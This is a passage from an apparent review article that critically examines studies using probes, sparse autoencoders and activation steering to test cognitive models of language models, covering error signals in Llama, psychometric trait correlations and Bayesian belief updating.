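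| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Simple features of the problem, such as the number of possible actions | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| The task's label | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Activations, with the simple features removed | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Activations, with the difficulties shuffled | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The activations did best, which is some evidence that they contain information about difficulty. The comparison with the task's label is uninformative, because a label that never occurred in training can't help with prediction. The researchers also chose the network layer that gave the lowest error on the held-out tasks, which makes the activations look somewhat better than they would on new tasks.

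They argue that the signal is stronger in the larger model. Removing simple features, such as the number of actions, reverses that order, with errors of 3.37 for the smaller model and 3.60 for the larger. Most of the larger model's advantage over the baselines came from information about these features. A comparison with the wording of the questions would also help, since the tasks about what can never happen probably resemble one another in wording as well as in difficulty.

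### Supplying the missing evidence

Better evidence for the second ability comes from experiments that changed the prompt. The researchers used a planning program to list the facts that could become true in each problem, and gave the list to Qwen3.5-27B without stating the answer. On questions about facts that can never become true, accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. A partial list lowered it to 37%, presumably because facts that could become true but were missing from the list looked impossible. A list altered to support a wrong answer also lowered accuracy. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the content of the list caused the changes.

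Huang and colleagues then treated the model given the evidence as a new respondent and estimated its abilities. The second ability rose by between 0.22 and 0.80, while the interval for the change in the first included zero. Gemma-4-12B gave a similar result. When Qwen instead had to write a program to produce the evidence itself, most of its programs contained errors and the second ability fell. Whenever its program produced a correct list, Qwen answered correctly.

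These results support the construct validity of the second dimension, because the researchers predicted what would raise it and tested the prediction. Nearly all the improvement came from one task, so the support is narrower than it appears from the estimates. With the full evidence, Qwen's accuracy went from 54% to 52% on landmarks and from 7% to 10% on impossible actions. Another method, in which the model reviewed its failed attempts and tried again, raised both abilities, although the researchers conclude that only the source of the enumeration affects the second.

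In the experiment, the model answered better when it was given a list of the possibilities than when it had to enumerate them itself. This does not show that the network has separate components for operational reasoning and enumeration, because supplying the list changes only the input.

### Psychological scales in people, outputs and activations

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, looked in activations for the correlations that psychologists find between traits. They had answers from 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. The 114 items produce 16 scores, which give 120 correlations between pairs of scores.

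The researchers put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and asked a language model to answer the other six as that student would. They repeated this for every student and every questionnaire with 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half had also been trained to follow instructions. The traits belong to the students and the model has to infer them, unlike in a personality test given to the model itself.

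Larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations better but also exaggerated it. The researchers measured the exaggeration as a slope, which is 1.5 if correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 between people's scores become 0.3 and 0.6 in a model's answers. Human correlations are somewhat too low because questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, which could make an accurate model appear to exaggerate. Correcting for this across the seven questionnaires left slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. The same correction across all 16 scores gave slopes below 1, but it is unreliable there because some of those scores rest on only two items.

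To compare the outputs with the activations, the team found a direction in the activations for each of the 16 scores. For loneliness, they wrote prompts describing people with the highest possible loneliness and people with the lowest, with random answers to everything else. The model then answered open questions, such as how the person spends a weekend, and the team subtracted its average activations for the least lonely people from those for the loneliest. If two traits are correlated in people, their directions should be similar. The last column below gives the correlation between the directions' similarities and the traits' correlations in people.

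| Model | Slope in answers | Slope from probe | Match between directions and human correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 1.53 | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 1.28 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.35 | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.00 | 1.63 | −0.06 |

The base models' answers showed the human pattern about as strongly as people's answers did, or more strongly, but the directions in their activations barely matched it, with no match above 0.14. So a model can reproduce the correlations in its answers without having this geometry in its activations. The base models may organise the information differently, or the method may suit them badly, since it relies on a model staying in character while it answers open questions.

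The size of the match also depends on which layer the researchers use. They chose the layer with the best match for each model. Choosing the layer by a fixed rule instead lowered the match for the large Qwen model from 0.66 to 0.51. Similar wording in the questionnaires explained almost none of the match.

The probe in the third column did find information in the base models. Hsu and colleagues trained it to predict students' real answers to items from a questionnaire that was not in the prompt, using the language model's activations just before it answered each item. The correlations between the probe's predictions had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77 in the nine models tested, a narrower range than the 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' own answers. One could conclude that even small models represent exaggerated correlations internally but fail to express them.

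The researchers tested whether the probe itself could produce the exaggeration. They generated artificial activations from scores with the human correlations, added noise, and applied the same probe. The slope was close to 1, the correct value, with little noise, but reached about 1.5 with a lot of noise. Noise makes the probe rely more on information that several scores share, so its predictions correlate more strongly with one another than the real scores do.

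Subtracting the estimated inflation left values between −0.09 and 0.66 for the nine models, and these still correlated at 0.88 with the slopes in the models' answers. But the researchers estimated the noise from the directions, not from the probe's own data, and they treat the adjusted values as approximate.

Shuffling the activations between students lowered the slope for the instruction-tuned Llama 8B from 1.70 to 0.25, so the probe does rely on information about individual students. This information might just be a copy of the answers in the prompt. Loneliness and life satisfaction are correlated in people, so a probe trained on real answers could predict one from a copy of the other, even if the network had not connected them. Shuffling can't detect this because it also separates each student from the copied answers. Fitting the same regression directly to the answers in the prompt would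 show how much the network adds.

Across the 14 variants, models whose directions matched the human correlations better also tended to exaggerate those correlations more in their answers, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation was 0.90 among the instruction-tuned models and 0.17 among the base models, but there were only seven of each. Hsu and colleagues say their results do not show that the directions mediate the models' answers. When they steered Llama 8B with directions obtained by regression, the effects on different traits in one run resembled the human correlations, with a correlation of 0.28. A separate run with the high-minus-low directions gave 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

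## Changing activations to test a cognitive model

When Hsu and colleagues steered a network with directions for psychological traits, they could check only whether the effects roughly resembled human correlations. A cognitive model allows more precise predictions. If a learner's choices depend on an error signal, removing the signal should stop the learning. If the choices depend on a belief, a given change in the belief should change them by a calculable amount. Researchers have tested both kinds of prediction by changing activations. Another team has used activations to suggest better cognitive models.

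### An error signal in Llama

Earlier studies had fitted learning models only to language models' choices. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examined the activations of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, while it played a simple game. In each episode, Llama first went left or right, which led to an apple or an orange but never earned points. It then chose left or right again and received points. The prompt contained the record of earlier episodes.

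The slot-machine learner's rule can't solve this game, because the first move never pays. Temporal difference learning also counts the value of the position that a move leads to. The temporal difference error is the gap between the value a player expected from a move and the value it received:

error = reward + γ × (best estimate for the next move) − old estimate

The discount, γ, sets how much future reward counts. As with the slot machines, the player then multiplies the error by the learning rate, α, and adds the result to the old estimate. Demircan and colleagues used Q-learning, a version that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every position, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1.

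Suppose a player's estimate is 4 for going left at the start and 8 for the better of the two actions at the apple. The player goes left, earns nothing and reaches the apple. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 8 − 4 = 3.92, so the estimate for going left rises from 4 to about 4.39. If the player then takes the better action and earns 9 points, the error is 9 − 8 = 1, and the estimate for that action rises to 8.1. A player with γ = 0 would ignore the apple's value, so if its estimates for the first move started at zero, they would stay there and it would never learn which way to go first.

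Llama often learned the best route, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. The researchers compared explanations of the larger model's choices using negative log-likelihood, which is lower when an explanation gives the actual choices a higher probability. Q-learning scored 2,729, and the version that ignores future reward scored 2,864. The difference per choice is small. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave the actual choice a typical probability of 55%, compared with 54% for the other version and 50% for guessing.

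A third explanation, that Llama repeats its most frequent earlier choices, scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. The comparison was unfair because the repetition model lacked an adjustable choice consistency, a parameter that could have been set to zero to at least match guessing. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to repeat themselves and suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

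They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from each of Llama's 80 blocks, which process the input in turn. In block 34, they found a feature that correlated at 0.58 with the errors of the fitted Q-learning model. The feature's activation jumped when the researchers changed the payoffs or the layout halfway through a game and the outcomes became surprising.

A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the feature's variation unexplained, and this was the best match in any block. The researchers also averaged the errors over the last four moves, partly because this window matched the activations well. The correlation would probably have been lower if they had chosen the feature and the window beforehand.

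The researchers then switched the feature off. Before each choice, they replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with this feature set to zero. Llama did significantly worse at the game, and its choices resembled Q-learning less. For comparison, they switched off the block 34 feature that had the lowest correlation with the error, and Llama's choices fitted Q-learning no worse than before.

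The comparison shows that the reconstruction alone did not cause the damage. It is weaker evidence that the effect was specific to the error signal, because the low-correlation feature may hardly be active during the game, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would switch off a feature that is equally active but unrelated to the error.

The researchers also held the error feature at −10. Features in later blocks then tracked both the errors and the Q-learning estimates much less closely, as expected if later blocks use the error to calculate values.

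Demircan and colleagues found similar signals in two other tasks. In one, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a grid of 25 squares. Switching off four error features made its predictions significantly worse, while switching off control features had very little effect.

The other task had no rewards. Llama read a long list of words produced by a random walk around a network of 15 words and predicted each next word. Temporal difference learning can still estimate which words tend to come up soon after the current one. Its errors correlated with Llama's features at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of how surprising each step was. Every word had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Switching off the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

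The study covered one language model, trained new autoencoders for each task, and did not trace how the network computes the error. It also did not test whether the effects were the size that Q-learning predicts. In the example above, an extra 2 points of error should raise the estimate for going left by 0.2. Researchers could increase the feature's activation after a particular move and measure whether, and by how much, Llama became more likely to repeat that move.

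### Error signals in later work

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out temporal difference learning while it reads a prompt. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a construction from *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025). In this construction, certain weights make each layer perform one round of updates on the whole record in the prompt, so successive layers repeat the algorithm. This makes the interpretation of Llama's feature more plausible, but Llama's training did not necessarily produce such weights.

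Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in mathematical reasoning. They defined the value of a partial solution as the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there. The error for each paragraph is the change in that chance, so a paragraph that raises it from 30% to 80% has an error of about 0.5. Probes could predict both quantities from less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. The researchers named the neurons that predict value "value neurons" and those that predict the error "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain.

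Using the predicted errors to choose between possible next paragraphs raised average accuracy across three models to 72.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Choosing at random gave 66.1%.

The researchers also switched off the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a Qwen model. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. When they switched off the same number of random neurons, accuracy stayed between 73% and 77%. They tested factual recall for one layer, and accuracy on the two tests changed by less than 4 percentage points.

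The drop to 1.2% accuracy is almost too large for the proposed interpretation to explain. A model that lost only its estimate of how well it is doing should choose worse steps but still be able to add, so the result suggests that the neurons also do something more basic. The factual tests do not rule this out, because general damage may matter less when the answer is only a few words long. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

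Other results show that a network's activations can contain an error signal that steering does not use. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verbs such as "give", which allow both "gave the child the ball" and "gave the ball to the child". People and language models tend to reuse the structure they have just seen, especially when it is unusual for the verb. If a verb takes the "to" structure 90% of the time, seeing it with "to" produces an error of 0.1, and seeing it without "to" produces an error of 0.9. A learner driven by errors should therefore adjust more in the second case.

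The researchers averaged Llama 2 13B's activations at the verb after the model had processed several sentences with the same structure. They then added this average to the activations for a new sentence. From the middle layers onwards, this made the same structure more likely, which reproduced the basic effect but not the stronger effect of unusual structures.

The steering vectors nevertheless contained the missing information. When Zhou and colleagues edited the part of each vector that encoded the error, Llama's preferences shifted by graded amounts, as error-driven learning predicts. The error signal could therefore be decoded and could influence the output, but the unedited vectors did not produce error-driven learning. The researchers limit this conclusion to vectors taken at the verb, and note that their error variable partly reflects which structure came before.

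A successful edit may change the model's behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. Switching off Llama's error feature during the game is therefore better evidence that the network relies on that feature.

### Belief as a prior plus evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) goes further in predicting amounts. In one of its tasks, a sentiment test with switched labels, the prompt contains sentences about finance labelled under a changed scheme, where good news might count as "negative", for example. After enough examples, a language model starts to apply the new scheme to other sentences. Steering can also push the model towards the new scheme.

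Their model treats the new scheme as a concept, c, and everything else as the alternative, c′. Bayes' rule says how examples should change the odds between the two:

P(c given examples) / P(c′ given examples) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(examples given c) / P(examples given c′)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, before any examples, and the second is the weight of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

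log odds = log prior odds + log evidence

Each further example has less effect on a language model than the one before, so evidence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of examples, N, as it would if they were independent and equally informative. Bigelow and colleagues therefore write the evidence as γN^(1−α), where γ is now the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks.

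For steering, they take the average activations for one label scheme, subtract the average for the other, and add m times this difference, d, to the network's activations, v. They assume that the log odds are a weighted sum of the activations, w·v, plus a constant. Since

w·(v + md) = w·v + m(w·d)

steering adds m times a fixed number, a = w·d, whatever examples are in the prompt. A shift that doesn't depend on the examples has the same effect as a change in the prior. With b for the original log prior odds, the complete model is

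log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

P(new label) = σ(log odds)

The switch comes where the log odds are zero and the two schemes are equally likely:

N* = [−(b + am) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Here is an example with invented values of b = −4, a = 1, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, which make the log odds −4 + m + 0.5√N:

| Examples in the prompt | Log odds without steering | New label without steering | New label with steering of m = 1 |
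|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 5% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 36 | −1 | 27% | 50% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 100 | 1 | 73% | 88% |

Steering always adds 1 to the log odds, but this raises the probability by 3 percentage points with no examples, by 23 with 36 or 64 examples, and by 15 with 100. Behaviour therefore changes slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The switch comes at 64 examples without steering, at 36 with it, and at 100 with steering in the opposite direction (m = −1).

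With a, b, γ and α fitted to the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, the cognitive model's predictions for switched labels correlated at 0.96 with the actual probabilities on held-out data. The main tests used five personas that developers normally train models to avoid, such as one that believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples of answers that matched it. The average held-out correlation across the personas was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. A test on the larger Llama 3.1 70B also gave 0.98. Predicted and actual switch points correlated at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

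The researchers held out some steering strengths, not whole personas or tasks. Over much of the range, the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so most of the held-out ones were probably close to strengths used to fit the cognitive model. Any smooth curve of roughly the right shape would do well on such a test. It would be harder to predict behaviour at strengths outside the fitted range, or to predict the effect of steering from prompts without steering.

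The researchers also report limits to the cognitive model. The correlation fell to 0.87 for personas that language models adopt more readily, such as one with an interest in science. Steering had no clear effect on another language model, phi-4-mini. Very strong steering made the answers in the persona tests move towards 50%, however many examples the prompt contained.

### Belief or an additive rule

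The results clearly support an additive rule, but processes other than Bayesian belief updating could also produce one. When a language model chooses between "yes" and "no", it calculates a score for each word, and the probability of "yes" relative to "no" is σ of the gap between the scores. Anything that changes this gap in equal steps will produce an S-curve, whether or not it represents a belief.

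The simplest alternative of this kind, that steering just makes "yes" more likely, cannot explain the results. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so steering had to make "yes" more likely for some statements and "no" more likely for others. Steering must therefore have affected something that depends on the statement's content, which could be a persona.

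It is less clear that steering changes a prior. In the equation, b and am occur only as a sum, so adding 1 to the log prior odds has the same effect as adding a fixed 1 to the evidence term. The data are therefore not enough to determine which of the two steering changes, and describing the change as one to the "prior" is an interpretation that comes from the theory.

Bayes' rule does not predict the diminishing returns either, unless the learner treats the examples as partly redundant. In the case above, the first example adds 0.5 to the log odds and the hundredth adds only 0.025. Bigelow and colleagues chose a form with diminishing returns because earlier studies had observed them in language models. If redundancy is the reason, the effect of each additional example should shrink more slowly when the examples are varied than when they are near-copies.

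All the examples in the experiments supported the new concept, so another test would use examples that differ in how much evidence they provide. For instance, if a scheme swaps "positive" and "negative" but leaves "neutral" unchanged, neutral sentences have the same label under both schemes. A Bayesian learner should therefore gain almost no evidence from them, and should treat ordinary labels on positive sentences as evidence against the new scheme. A rule that responds only to the number of examples would predict neither result.

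The fit also describes averages over many prompts and questions, so an average of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the language model is undecided about any one sentence. Bigelow and colleagues note that their cognitive model fits the averages better than it fits the raw data. Checking the predictions sentence by sentence would show whether belief changes gradually within a single prompt, as the equation describes.

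### How the two cases answer the four questions

The error signal and the belief model have different gaps in their evidence:

| Question about the fitted variable | Error signal in Llama 3 70B | Belief in a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe decode it from the activations? | Partly: a feature correlates with it at 0.58 | Assumed in deriving the model, with indirect support from steering |
| Does changing it change behaviour as predicted? | In the expected direction, but without a test of the amount | Yes, including the amount, for moderate steering |
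| Is the effect specific? | Some evidence from weakly correlated control features | Little evidence |
| Does it carry the effect in the original task? | Some evidence, because removing it impairs learning | Still open |

A researcher could answer the last question for the belief model by giving the network 100 examples while holding its activations along the steering direction at the value they have without examples. If the examples affect the probability of the new label only through this direction, that probability should fall from 73% back to 2%, using the invented values above.

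There is a hint that other routes matter. Bigelow and colleagues calculated some steering vectors from prompts with several examples. These vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction from those calculated without examples, and had a weaker effect after being scaled to the same length. If examples and steering simply moved the activations along one shared line, the direction should have stayed about the same.

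Researchers can test specificity more easily, using unrelated tasks and random steering directions as controls. For the error signal, they could check whether switching off the feature harms Llama's performance on tasks that don't involve learning from rewards or repeated sequences.

### Using activations to improve a cognitive model

Activations can be useful in cognitive science even when a fitted variable is not part of a mechanism. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used a language model's activations to generate ideas about how people make decisions. They grouped sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, into 270 "parcels" according to which inputs activated the features. Another language model then described what each parcel seemed to do.

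They applied this to a human version of the two-step game, in which each first move usually leads to one particular place but sometimes to another. The classical model assumes that people mix two strategies, repeating moves that have been rewarded and planning from knowledge of where moves lead. For some people, Gemma predicted choices better than the classical model. The researchers summarised which parcels were associated with Gemma's advantage and gave GPT-5.2 the summaries and the behavioural data. One GPT-5.2 agent proposed changes to the classical model, and another turned them into code.

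A second branch of the project used the same agents and the same search budget, but only the behavioural data. The results below are Akaike information criteria, averaged over people whose data the agents had not used to develop the models. Lower values are better:

| Cognitive model | Parameters | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Developed from behaviour only | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
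| Developed with parcel summaries | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The branch with parcel summaries did best on both data sets, beating the behaviour-only branch by 6.3 and 7.6 points. Its model lets the balance between the two strategies vary with uncertainty, and adds lapses from fatigue and sudden changes of rule. The behaviour-only branch also added lapses and a changing balance, so the agents could find some of these ideas without information from inside Gemma.

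The advantage depends on how heavily the criterion penalises parameters, and here the Bayesian criterion penalises them more than the Akaike criterion. The two data sets average 250 and 400 trials per person, so under the Bayesian criterion the classical model would score better on both, by about 286 to 347 on the first and 498 to 562 on the second. The behaviour-only model would also score better under this criterion than the one developed with parcel summaries.

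Sun and colleagues also kept only the equations fixed for the held-out people. They refitted the parameters to each person's complete set of choices and measured the fit on those same choices, which made the models easier to fit than "held-out" would normally mean. They could instead have fitted the parameters to the first half of each person's choices and predicted the second half, which would also have made the choice of criterion less important. They did not test whether the difference between the branches was statistically significant.

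Even a reliable difference would not show why the summaries helped. The parcel descriptions mention processes such as tracking uncertainty and changing policy, and these words might prompt GPT-5.2 to propose good models whether or not Gemma's activations support those models. To test this, a third branch could receive the descriptions of randomly chosen parcels. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the vocabulary rather than from Gemma's activations during the game.

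The new model describes people's choices and does not show that Gemma decides the same way. To test that, the researchers would have to fit the model to Gemma's choices in the game, then change the parcels for uncertainty and see whether the balance between Gemma's strategies shifted as the equations predict. They have already steered parcels in another setting, raising the share of harmful requests Gemma refused from 38.3% to 98.6%.
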